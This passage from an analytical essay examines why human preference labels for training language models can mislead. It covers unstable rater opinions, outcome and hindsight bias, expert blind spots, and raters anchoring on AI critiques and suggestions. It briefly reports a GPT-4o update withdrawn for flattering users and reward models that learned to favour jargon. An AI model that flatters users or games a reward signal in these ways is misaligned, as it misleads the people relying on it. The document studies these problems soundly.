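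The rater may still have been wrong about the lease, and a tenant who relied on her choice might have paid an extra month's rent. That is a good reason for a developer to train on B, but it is based on the lease and what tenants need, and the developer can no longer claim to be only giving the rater what she wanted all along.

Raters without a view also distort the count of reversals. Say 20% of raters have no view and choose at random each time. When a developer shows everyone the lease and asks again, half of that group, or 10% of all raters, will switch by chance. If the clause corrects a false belief in one in ten of the others, that adds another 8%. The developer sees 18% of raters reverse, but more than half of those reversals happen by chance. He could estimate how many raters switch by chance by asking a comparison group the same question twice with no new information. If the help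 includes a hint that everyone without a view follows, the final verdicts will agree much more closely, and he could easily mistake that agreement for convergence on the truth.

Constructed preferences are harder to deal with because they contain some information. A developer can reasonably infer a weak preference for friendliness if a rater picks the friendlier summary in 75% of the situations in which he asks her. But he also decides what she looks at before she answers again. The termination clause makes her think about notice periods, while complaints from tenants who found their summaries cold and confusing would make her think about tone. Both are relevant, and each could produce an "informed" reversal in a different direction.

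A developer might respond by keeping only raters who give the same answer every time. This would remove many non-attitudes, but it wouldn't show that the remaining verdicts measure what he wants. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each can apply her own reading consistently. A lease rater who thinks "better" means "nicer to read" will choose A on Monday and again on Friday. She does find A nicer to read, but the developer meant to ask about something else.

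### The rational agent inside the person

Economists have had the same dispute about shoppers, over preference purification, which means correcting people's choices for error to find what they truly prefer. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this method treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

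One of their examples is a 1990 experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and then named the price at which they would sell it. The median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Having just received a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, so the gap looks irrational, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

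Even perfect reasoning need not produce a preference that is independent of how the options are displayed. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also unlimited attention, knowledge, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. Suppose these facts still don't establish that one option is better overall. Like Joe, he feels drawn to whichever dish is at the front, and he breaks no rule of sound reasoning if he takes it. Joe, too, may have no preference independent of the display for an economist to recover.

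Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For example, when energy companies sell exactly the same product at different prices, a customer makes a mistake by picking a more expensive tariff because the pricing is complicated. The tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, and nobody doubts that the customer wants to pay less, but there is no similar ranking for cake and fruit.

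The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose account of preference was among those they had criticized, replied that economists can purify preferences without assuming an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, these facts about the actual person are enough to show that health matters more to him than sweets. Hausman also suggested that experimenters could find out what people prefer by offering them the options in a setting free of bias.

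Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, answered by adding detail to Joe's story. He cares about his health, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people shouldn't follow their resolutions too rigidly. He regrets the cake when he sees his waistline in the mirror, but when hungry in the cafeteria he would regret having brought too little money to buy it. To say that Joe's preference at the mirror is his true one, Hausman would have to assume that Joe has a hidden capacity to weigh these things correctly, which brings back the inner rational agent. Asking Joe which situation shows his true self doesn't help if his answer depends on which situation he is in. Preference reversal also shows how hard it is to find settings free of bias, since neither choosing nor pricing looks biased.

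They conclude that there is no general reason to expect such preferences to exist. Some people could still have them. If Joe regretted the cake at the mirror, on the way home and in the cafeteria queue, Hausman's reading would be convincing. The exchange mainly shows that the economist has to check whether a person has such a preference. Similarly, a developer can't infer from one informed reversal that the rater wanted B all along, because the rater has expressed that preference in only one set of conditions.

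### Consistency as a substitute

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by separating two ideas of rationality. An inner agent seems necessary if rationality is procedural, meaning that a person must reach her preferences by sound reasoning. Structural rationality requires only that her attitudes fit together, however she came by them. On this account, her purified preferences are the ones she would have if her attitudes were consistent but otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones, so there is no need to assume that a rational agent already exists inside her. If Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit, and intends to take the cake, the smallest change that makes him consistent may be to intend to take the fruit instead.

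But Joe could become just as consistent by giving up his intention to stay healthy. Beck would break such ties with other evidence about what is good for people, such as the widely shared view that health is good for them. This seems reasonable, but it changes the argument for informed verdicts. A rater might say she wants reliable summaries but vote for A, knowing it is unreliable. She could resolve the conflict by changing her vote or by admitting that she doesn't care much about reliability. A developer who decides that she should change her vote because tenants need reliable summaries is relying on his own view of what is good. The method also gives little guidance about a rater with no relevant attitudes, since either vote would be consistent with her other attitudes.

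A more promising way to save the first premise comes from the economist Douglas Bernheim, whose approach Thoma (2020) defends against Sugden's criticism in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*. Bernheim agrees that people construct their preferences when they have to choose, but he thinks they construct them from underlying attitudes to the features of each option. These attitudes can exist beforehand even if the ranking of the options doesn't. Thoma adds that a person's choice can then be a mistake by her own standards, if she went wrong in getting from her attitudes to the choice. If her choices between two options differ across conditions and nobody can show that any of them was a mistake, the economist should accept that the question of which she prefers has no answer.

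This version doesn't require exact values. Suppose the lease rater's attitudes are vague, so that a correct notice period is worth anywhere from 5 to 20 points to her depending on the day, and a friendly tone anywhere from 1 to 4. If A has the friendlier tone but only B has the period right, she prefers B every day, and a vote for A because she believed A had the period right is a mistake. Suppose instead that both summaries have the period right, A is still friendlier, and B's only advantage is a note about bicycle storage that is worth 1 to 5 points to her. Which summary she prefers will then vary with the day, and she has no settled preference that more information about the lease could reveal.

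### Which rating tasks meet the premise

The premise is safest when raters judge factual accuracy. Whether a sentence is true doesn't depend on the rater, just as which energy tariff is cheapest doesn't. She only has to want to answer correctly, and instructions and pay can ensure that. The premise is less safe when raters give a factual answer a general score. One PRISM rater gave the same accurate explanation of whether one can bury a geocache (a container hidden for others to find) scores of 89 and 15. She may have cared a good deal about truth but not known what the score was supposed to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues classed seven of the eight inconsistent ratings of factual exchanges as non-attitudes.

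It is less certain that raters have a preference about tone before they are asked. Many people have settled likes and dislikes, and someone who can't stand exclamation marks will probably mark them down every time. But a rater may want warmth in a message about a bereavement and find the same warmth irritating in a lease. If the developer doesn't tell her what the text is for, she has to imagine a use, and she may imagine a different one next time. When the difference in tone is slight, as between two polite greetings, she may have no preference at all.

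The premise that raters have a preference before they are asked looks weakest for political balance. The unstable answers Converse found were to political questions, and the neutral reply about Kanye West shows how one rater can move between two reasonable standards. Committed partisans may answer more consistently, but that might only reflect which side they are on. Many other raters have probably never decided whether a balanced answer should give each side equal space, follow the weight of evidence or decline to take a position. A rater who changes her verdict after reading a briefing may have settled that question for the first time.

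Whether raters already have a preference about harm depends on what the developer asks. PluriHarms also includes four pairs in which the researchers judged one request worse than the other, for example because it targets younger children. People scored the milder request more than 15 points above the worse one in only 7.9% of 392 cases. Raters therefore seem to have fairly firm views about which of two clearly different requests is more harmful. They are much less steady about how harmful a request is on a scale of 0 to 100, as the reactor example shows, so a label that depends on where someone draws the line between harmful and harmless is also unsteady. It is reasonable to assume that raters already have a preference when they compare a recipe for a nerve agent with a rude joke, but that may well be false when they judge whether the joke alone is harmful enough to refuse.

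## How informed and expert raters go wrong

A rater who knows what she wants can still choose badly. The second premise is that, once informed, she applies her preference without serious biases. Information removes some errors but makes others possible. A rater who hears that an answer had a bad result may hold that against the answer, and one who knows a legal term may overestimate how many other people know it.

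### Judging advice by how it turned out

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. Chest pain had forced the man to stop working. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of the people who have it. The students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

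It is often reasonable to judge a decision by its result, because a surgeon whose patient dies may have ignored a warning sign. Baron and Hershey removed this reason by giving students everything the physician knew, including the risk of death, so the result was no further evidence about the quality of his thinking. Across seven matched pairs of medical decisions, students rated those that ended well 0.70 points higher on average. But they gave both versions the same rating in 46% of comparisons, and many explained that they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

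*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer.

| Who decided to operate | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Most of these participants thought the outcome should count. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), the average answer was above 4 in every version. They may have been applying a rule they believed in, but they answered this question after rating the decision and may have been justifying their ratings. The 44 people who said the outcome should not count provide clearer evidence of bias, because they still rated the decision higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96).

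The same thing could happen with advice from an AI system. Suppose a tenant asks whether to give notice before she has signed the lease on her next flat. The system advises her to go ahead, because 92% of such leases go through and waiting would cost her a month's rent. A rater who learns that her lease fell through will probably mark the answer down, even if it was good advice.

How much this matters depends on which outcomes the raters see. If they rated this advice as people rated the physician's decision, its average rating over all tenants would be 0.92 × 1.81 + 0.08 × 0.45, or about 1.70, so the rare failures would hardly lower it. But if the developer hears only from tenants who complain, the average will be close to 0.45. Rating answers after a simulated outcome, as Liang and colleagues do, is therefore safer if the simulation covers many outcomes rather than one.

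Baron and Hershey also point out that an outcome gives no information about how much the decision maker values each possible result. The failed agreement doesn't show how much the tenant cared about saving a month's rent compared with the risk of having nowhere to live. A developer still has to find out the tenant's true preference some other way.

### Thinking the answer was obvious

People who learn what happened also tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (2003, first published in 1975) gave students a short passage about a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been, based on the passage. Students who were told no result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%.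 False reports also raised estimates. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those told no result.

Fischhoff ran 24 such comparisons, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in therapy. In all of them, people rated an outcome as more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. This alone doesn't prove an error, because a result can teach people something about the situation, and nobody can say exactly how likely the British were to win a war that happened once. So Fischhoff told another group the result and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than people who hadn't been told. They either didn't notice how knowing the result had changed their judgment or couldn't undo the change.

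The size of the effect is less certain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online record of attempts to repeat well-known studies, lists one success and two failures. In the successful attempt, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with an effect of only 0.12 when they combined all their comparisons. In the other failed attempt, Pinto (2024) also looked at depressive symptoms and summarised the result in almost the same words as Seda and colleagues, so the two studies may not be independent. Psychologists have found hindsight bias in many other settings, but these results are a reason not to rely on the 10.8-point figure.

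Even a modest hindsight bias could distort ratings of forecasts. Suppose a tenant asks how likely her landlord is to sell the building this year, and the evidence supports an answer of 30%. A rater who knows the outcome and has a hindsight bias of about 11 points compares that answer with an overconfident answer of 15%. If the landlord didn't sell, the rater will think the chance of a sale was only 19% and prefer the 15% answer. If he did sell, the rater will think the chance was 41% and prefer the 30% answer. Landlords in this position keep the building 70% of the time, so the rater will prefer the overconfident answer in 70% of comparisons. A model trained on these ratings would learn to express more confidence than the evidence supports.

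Hindsight bias can also affect how a developer judges the raters. The rater who chose Summary A had two minutes and no lease to check. Once the developer knows that the lease requires two months' notice, the summary's error looks glaring to him, and he may conclude that anyone who chose A was careless. Fischhoff warned that people who second-guess a decision in this way will blame the person and leave the system unchanged. Here, the developer might replace the rater when he should have given her the lease.

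### What experts assume other people know

Expert raters can misjudge answers meant for beginners because of the curse of knowledge, the tendency of people who know something to overestimate how many others know it too. A housing lawyer who has known the phrase "joint and several liability" for years may not notice that a summary needs to explain it, while a tenant who doesn't know the phrase can tell at once that the summary is no use to her. In the four experiments of *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (2023), participants studied trivia questions and estimated what percentage of novices would know each answer. Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to remove it.

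Economists have modelled the effect as a weighted average of what the expert knows and what the novice knows. If a lawyer is estimating how many tenants will understand a summary that she understands perfectly, the model becomes

estimated share = w × 100% + (1 − w) × actual share

where w measures how strong the curse is. At w = 0 she estimates correctly, and at w = 1 she assumes that every tenant understands whatever she does.

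Suppose she must choose between two new, accurate summaries of the lease. The detailed one covers more but uses legal terms, while the plain one covers less but uses everyday words. She wants to pick the one that helps tenants most, and her w is 0.5.

| | Detailed summary | Plain summary |
|---|---|---|
| Value to a tenant who understands it | 10 | 6 |
| Tenants who actually understand it | 30% | 90% |
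| Average value to tenants | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Tenants she expects to understand it | 65% | 95% |
| Average value she expects | 6.5 | 5.7 |

The lawyer picks the detailed summary, which is worse for tenants, even though she makes no mistake about the law and wants the same thing they do. A tenant with two minutes to choose would probably pick the plain summary and be right. If the developer used the lawyer's verdict as the gold standard, he would count the better choice as an error. With these numbers, the lawyer picks the wrong summary whenever w is above about 0.38.

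In this case the developer can check the lawyer's guess by giving each summary to a group of tenants and asking them how and when they have to give notice.

### A lawyer with different priorities

The lawyer may also know exactly what tenants understand and still prefer a different summary because she cares about different things. For example, two summaries might both state the notice period correctly in plain words, but one is three sentences long, while the other runs to two pages and also covers how to deliver the notice, what happens if it arrives late and which exceptions a court might allow. The lawyer gives completeness 8 points and brevity 2, while a tenant who only wants to know when to write to her landlord reverses those weights. Without either of them making a mistake, the lawyer picks the long summary and the tenant picks the short one.

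In the earlier expected-value calculation, the two raters have the same beliefs about the facts (p) but put different values on each answer (v). The argument for informed verdicts assumes that the expert differs from the lay rater only in p. That may be nearly true of pharmacists and their customers, since both want the headache to stop. It is less likely when lawyers judge writing for tenants, or when programmers judge an explanation for someone who will never write a program.

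In practice, experts' knowledge and priorities are hard to separate because experts often acquire them together. The lawyer may value completeness because she has seen tenants lose a month's rent after delivering a notice in the wrong way. If so, her preference reflects a fact the tenant doesn't know, and the tenant might choose the long summary after hearing it. But if she values completeness only because she has spent twenty years among people who admire thorough documents, she has no such fact to offer.

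A developer can't avoid the problem by wording the question carefully. If he asks the lawyer which summary is better, she may answer with her own priorities. If he asks which one a tenant would find more useful, she has to predict what tenants understand, and she may overestimate it because of the curse of knowledge. The second question is still usually better, because he can test her prediction on tenants.

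A reward model may also exaggerate a slight leaning in the labels. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to add more of one feature, such as jargon, to answers while changing little else. One rewrite turned a plain sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs and took the majority verdict. On the jargon pairs, reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time and favoured jargon more often than people did.

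Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked at 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train those reward models. Where only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. This preference is small and may be justified, since technical answers are sometimes more accurate. The reward models seem to have learned to reward the jargon itself, although a correlation can't prove where they learned it. If specialists prefer technical wording more than ordinary raters do, a model trained on their labels could reward jargon even more strongly.

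### When experts disagree with one another

A gold label records one verdict for each question, even if the experts were divided. Suppose that after careful study, 70% of housing lawyers would pick the long summary and 30% the short one. Two lawyers chosen at random will agree only 58% of the time. A developer who consults one lawyer has a 70% chance of getting the majority view. A majority vote of three lawyers raises that chance to 78%, and a vote of nine raises it to about 90%.

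Suppose 70% of lawyers prefer the longer of two summaries and 30% prefer the shorter, and one randomly chosen lawyer labels each of many such pairs. A rater who agrees with the majority of lawyers every time will score only 70%. The missing 30 points look like her errors, but they come from which lawyer happened to label each pair. A lay rater who always picks the shorter summary will score 30% and look incompetent, although 30% of lawyers agree with her.

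A larger panel of lawyers helps if there is a correct answer and the lawyers make unrelated mistakes, because those mistakes tend to cancel out. But if the lawyers disagree because some value completeness more than others do, adding lawyers only shows more precisely which preference is more common among them, and that preference doesn't override the preference of a tenant who wants a three-sentence answer.

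Training on a single label also discards how close the vote was. If the long summary gets 70% of the votes, the reward model's formula gives it a lead of about 0.85, as it did for Summary A earlier. If the developer instead records the long summary as the winner every time, no finite lead fits the data perfectly. Training then keeps pushing the scores apart until something else stops it, so the reward model scores a contested choice as if it were a clear one.

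Disagreement doesn't prove that a question has no correct answer, however. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark specific errors in answers written by language models. On a scale that corrects for chance and equals 1 when everyone agrees, agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer refused a reasonable request but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Factual errors aren't a matter of taste, but they take more work to find than refusals, and some raters probably did less of that work than others.

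### Where knowing more does help

The case for better-informed raters is strongest when hurried raters respond to tone. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed language models to answer some requests cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and others with great authority. Crowdworkers saw the answers but not the instructions. One group scored the answers' overall quality, and another marked errors.

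To estimate how many errors the answers contained, Hosking and colleagues checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. They call these checks "expert" annotations, in quotation marks, and admit that the checks are not strictly unbiased because they also designed the experiment. They read the answers carefully but were not specialists in each subject. Judged against these checks, crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive.

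Tone even reversed the comparison between cautious answers and answers written without any instruction about tone. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in the cautious answers, while Hosking and colleagues found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. A crowdworker who wanted to find false statements and saw more of them in the cautious answers was therefore wrong by her own standard. Anyone can confirm this by checking the statements, without assuming that the first checkers were unbiased.

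The correlation between overall quality and assertiveness, 0.68, is harder to interpret because, as Hosking and colleagues point out, they can't tell which causes which. Confidence may make an answer seem good, or raters may think an answer sounds confident because it is good. Some readers may also prefer a writer who sounds sure. Checking the facts would correct raters who mistook confidence for quality, but it wouldn't change a preference for confident writing.

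Experience can also protect people from inconsistencies like those in the previous section. Collins's *Expertise and bias* describes a 2002 experiment in which the economist John List asked people to value two bundles of baseball cards, one with ten cards and the other with the same ten plus three inferior ones. Non-experts valued the ten cards more highly when they saw one bundle at a time, but preferred the thirteen when they saw both together. Professional card dealers did not reverse their preference. In a second experiment, experienced dealers also avoided the endowment effect, the tendency seen in the coffee mug example to ask more for something merely because one owns it.

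Dealers have an advantage that many raters lack, because cards have a market price and adding three cards to a bundle can't lower the bundle's price. Experience also seems to help mainly within a person's own field. Collins cites a study in which medical experts were no better than students at ignoring sunk costs (money or effort that can't be recovered) when the scenarios weren't about medicine. A housing lawyer may be very reliable on notice periods but no better than anyone else at judging whether a joke in the summary will annoy a tenant.

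Expert judgment was more useful than user data in at least one prominent case. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to the company, some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But data from users who had tried the update looked good, and OpenAI released it.

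The update's failure alone does not show that OpenAI should have trusted the testers. OpenAI wrote its account afterward, when vague doubts looked like a clear warning. Outcome bias also makes the decision to release look worse than it may have been. To judge how much weight such doubts deserve, OpenAI would also have to count how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

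## How assistance can pull a rater towards its own verdict

A rater who works with an AI assistant may adopt the assistant's mistakes as well as make her own. The third premise rules this out by assuming that help affects her verdict only through the evidence it supplies.

Suppose the lease rater reads a language model's critique before she chooses. According to the critique, Summary A gets the notice period wrong (clause 14 requires two months) and leaves out the charge for late rent, and Summary B is better.

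The quotation from clause 14 is evidence she can check against the lease, and it counts in favour of B no matter who found it. But the critique is also selective. It lists two flaws in A and none in B, although B may leave out the late charge too. It also implies that B is better, so she could pick B without reading the reasons. Given two flaws, she may not search for a third herself, and if the critique had left out the notice period, she might have missed it as well.

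The argument for treating a rater's new verdict as correct applies only when evidence changed her mind. Anchoring occurs when a suggested verdict pulls her judgment further than the evidence behind it warrants. Over-reliance is the wider problem of trusting an assistant when it is wrong, whether because the rater is anchored, persuaded by bad reasoning or saving effort.

If the assistant has a good record on notice periods, its bare verdict can still count as evidence, like the fact-checking tool's warning in the earlier example. But that record is not evidence of how much she values a friendly tone.

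### More flaws and lower ratings

An early test of AI critiques shows how hard it is to separate these effects. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find as many flaws as they could in short summaries, each about one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In half the cases, raters also saw up to eight criticisms from a language model, ranked by the model's estimate of how helpful each was, and could adopt any of them with one click. The same model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the others, some of whom had planted a flaw that was hard to detect.

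| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws that raters found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9, perhaps because the summaries were worse than unassisted raters had realised, or perhaps because assisted raters had just read a list of complaints and no praise. The model had to produce criticisms even for a perfect summary. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and most were omissions. Every summary leaves things out, so a rater may agree that something is missing and mark the summary down for it without asking whether she would have minded if the model hadn't pointed it out.

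At least some of the change was discovery, because raters found the planted flaws more often with help, and those flaws were there whether or not anyone pointed them out. But if the share of valid criticisms hardly changed while their number rose, the number of invalid ones must have risen too, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, or roughly one more invalid criticism for every two more valid ones. The people who had written the misleading summaries decided which criticisms were valid.

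The validity of a criticism also doesn't show how much it should lower a rating. To find that out, Saunders and colleagues would have needed another group of raters who saw, for example, a list of each summary's strengths. If that group's ratings had risen as much as the ratings of those who saw criticisms fell, where the raters' attention was directed would explain much of the drop.

The critiques may also have replaced some of the raters' own searching. Assisted raters reported about 50% more flaws than unassisted raters, but they adopted about as many from the model as unassisted raters found in total, so they wrote only about half as many criticisms themselves. They edited only 15.3% of the criticisms they adopted. Some raters would no doubt have found the adopted flaws anyway and clicked to save typing.

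For RLHF, it matters more whether critiques change which of two answers a rater prefers. If both summaries lose 0.7 points, the preference between them stays the same. Saunders and colleagues first tried a comparison-based task but found it harder to work with.

### Bugs that reviewers missed

Computer code is a better test, because whether a program has a bug is a matter of fact. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to point out problems in code written by ChatGPT. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs and describe them, so the researchers knew what a reviewer should find. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about fifty minutes on each review.

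Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete reviews than people working alone. They often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's but more than those of unassisted people, so they filtered out only some of the bad criticism.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT identified a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who judged "flawless" answers without critiques marked them down as severely only 6% of the time.

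This comparison probably overstates the critiques' effect. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had identified a problem, and those answers may have been worse than the rest. A fairer comparison would have had other raters judge the same answers without seeing the critiques. Even with the critiques, raters usually made up their own minds, rejecting or discounting the critique in the other 76% of cases.

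### Suggestions without evidence

Anchoring is easier to see when the help is little more than a verdict. In an experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations alongside a simulated AI system that preferred candidates of particular races. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias when they chose without suggestions, but their choices matched the system's picks about 90% of the time when it was severely biased.

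The researchers had built the bias into the recommendations, so it reflected nothing new about the candidates. Anyone who used the assisted choices as the gold standard would have scored the nearly unbiased choices as mistakes.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied suggested answers on a larger scale, using questions with known correct answers. The researchers showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure, and participants had to say whether it was correct. They believed an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them.

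The researchers varied three things independently. Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to reject it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could earn a bonus by finishing among the most accurate 10%. The researchers then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion and three a correct one.

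Participants missed 18% of errors where the suggestion garbled a number and about 23% of those where it came from the wrong cell of the table, but 69% of those they could recognise only by understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. They also made needless corrections, with 79% rejecting one table's correct suggestion, which took specialist knowledge to confirm. If each of the four wrong suggestions contained a different kind of error, these figures and the overall accuracy imply that participants missed about a third of the errors and rejected about a third of the correct suggestions.

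When participants had to do the extra work of typing a figure to reject a suggestion, they accepted more wrong suggestions and rejected fewer correct ones. These effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics. But the tables and suggestions were the same in both conditions, so the evidence can't explain why the verdicts differed.

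Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier, those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors, while the sceptics made more needless corrections but were more accurate overall. Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. As its authors acknowledge, *Bias in the Loop* has one serious gap, because nobody judged the tables without suggestions. The 69% could therefore reflect anchoring or just the difficulty of the rules.

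*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports an older and much smaller experiment, in which 21 students decided whether tweets supported, opposed or merely mentioned government measures against the pandemic, or were unrelated to them. On a set of control tweets, students without suggestions matched the experts' labels 71% of the time. Students who saw a model's suggestions matched them 91% of the time, or 83% if the model kept updating on the students' labels.

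The control tweets behind this apparently large improvement came from the same 200 expert-labelled tweets that the researchers had used to build the model. The model's suggestions matched the experts' labels on 97% of the control tweets in the first of these groups and 94% in the second. A student who copied every suggestion without reading the tweets would have done better than any group did. The model was right on only 68% of the tweets held back from its training.

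The students' agreement with one another is also suspicious. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.78 with the fixed model's suggestions. The experts who wrote the guidelines had reached only 0.54 before they discussed their differences. The suggestions seem to have hidden real ambiguity in the tweets. Still, the students were clearly reading at least some of the tweets, because they rejected more than a quarter of the suggestions and corrected some obvious errors. For example, the model had labelled a tweet about Naomi Campbell's protective suit as a comment on government policy.

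### Which kinds of help cause over-reliance

A developer can show raters the evidence without the verdict. The Google DeepMind experiment by Jain and colleagues, described earlier, tested this by showing different groups different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident, split by whether its verdict was right.

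| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two opposing cases (debate) | About the same as with no help | About the same as with no help |

Showing raters only the evidence helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right but misled raters when it was wrong, so there was no significant gain overall. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. Showing only the verdict had no clear harmful effect, perhaps because raters had no explanation to persuade them. The instructions warned every group that the assistant could be misleading.

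The evidence-only result may look better than it is. Jain and colleagues classified the assistant as wrong if its final verdict was wrong, but it could still have found accurate, useful web pages and misread them. In those cases raters were relying on good evidence, so the result doesn't show how people respond when the evidence itself is misleading.

The benefit also faded with practice. In a later round, the more experienced raters judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly without help, compared with 75.1% in the first round. On the hard sentences, evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate.

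*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar pattern when people checked AI answers against a document. Retrieved passages and explanations from a language model both made checking more efficient without reducing overall accuracy. But people who saw explanations relied more on the AI's answers and were worse at detecting its errors, while those who saw passages relied on the answers less, sometimes too little. Seeing an explanation seems to have made people trust the AI that wrote the answer, even though they did not trust the explanations themselves more than the passages or the document alone.

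Debate might counter this by giving raters an argument for each side. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, judges were right more often after hearing two opposing advocates than after hearing one. Jain and colleagues gave raters two versions of the fact-checker's output, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. This prevented over-reliance, but raters did no better than without help and significantly worse than with evidence alone. They may have ignored both arguments.

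Access to the facts could explain the different results. Khan's judges had only the debaters' quotations to rely on, while Jain's raters could search the web. In their review of earlier studies, Jain and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Their own debate format had one round, with no chance to reply, so it is weak evidence about longer debates.

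### How much of a gain consists of new mistakes

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of answers and an answer key. A rater working alone picks the right answer in 700 pairs. An assistant picks the right answer in 850, and its errors are independent of hers. When they disagree, she adopts its verdict 80% of the time.

| Before help | Pairs | Verdicts she reverses | Right after help |
|---|---|---|---|
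| Both right | 595 | 0 | 595 |
| Rater right, assistant wrong | 105 | 84 | 21 |
| Rater wrong, assistant right | 255 | 204 | 204 |
| Both wrong | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 288 | 820 |

The rater's accuracy rises from 70% to 82%, and the developer may reasonably prefer her new labels. But 84 of her 288 reversals, or 29%, replaced a right verdict with a wrong one. If he records every reversal as a corrected mistake, he will be wrong about those 84, and he can't identify them without the answer key.

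In this example she yields just as often when the assistant is wrong as when it is right, so its explanations haven't helped her tell when it is right. She would do even better, with 850 right, if she copied its every verdict. Suppose instead that the assistant supplies evidence she can check, and she yields in 80% of disagreements when it is right but only 20% when it is wrong. She then makes 225 reversals, only 21 of them harmful, and ends with 883 right, more than either she or the assistant could get alone.

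Assistance can also make a panel's majority vote less accurate, even when it makes each rater more accurate. If nine unaided raters made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for the panel of nine lawyers. If all nine use the assistant in the first example, the majority is right only about 85% of the time, because most of them now misjudge the same pairs and their errors no longer cancel out.

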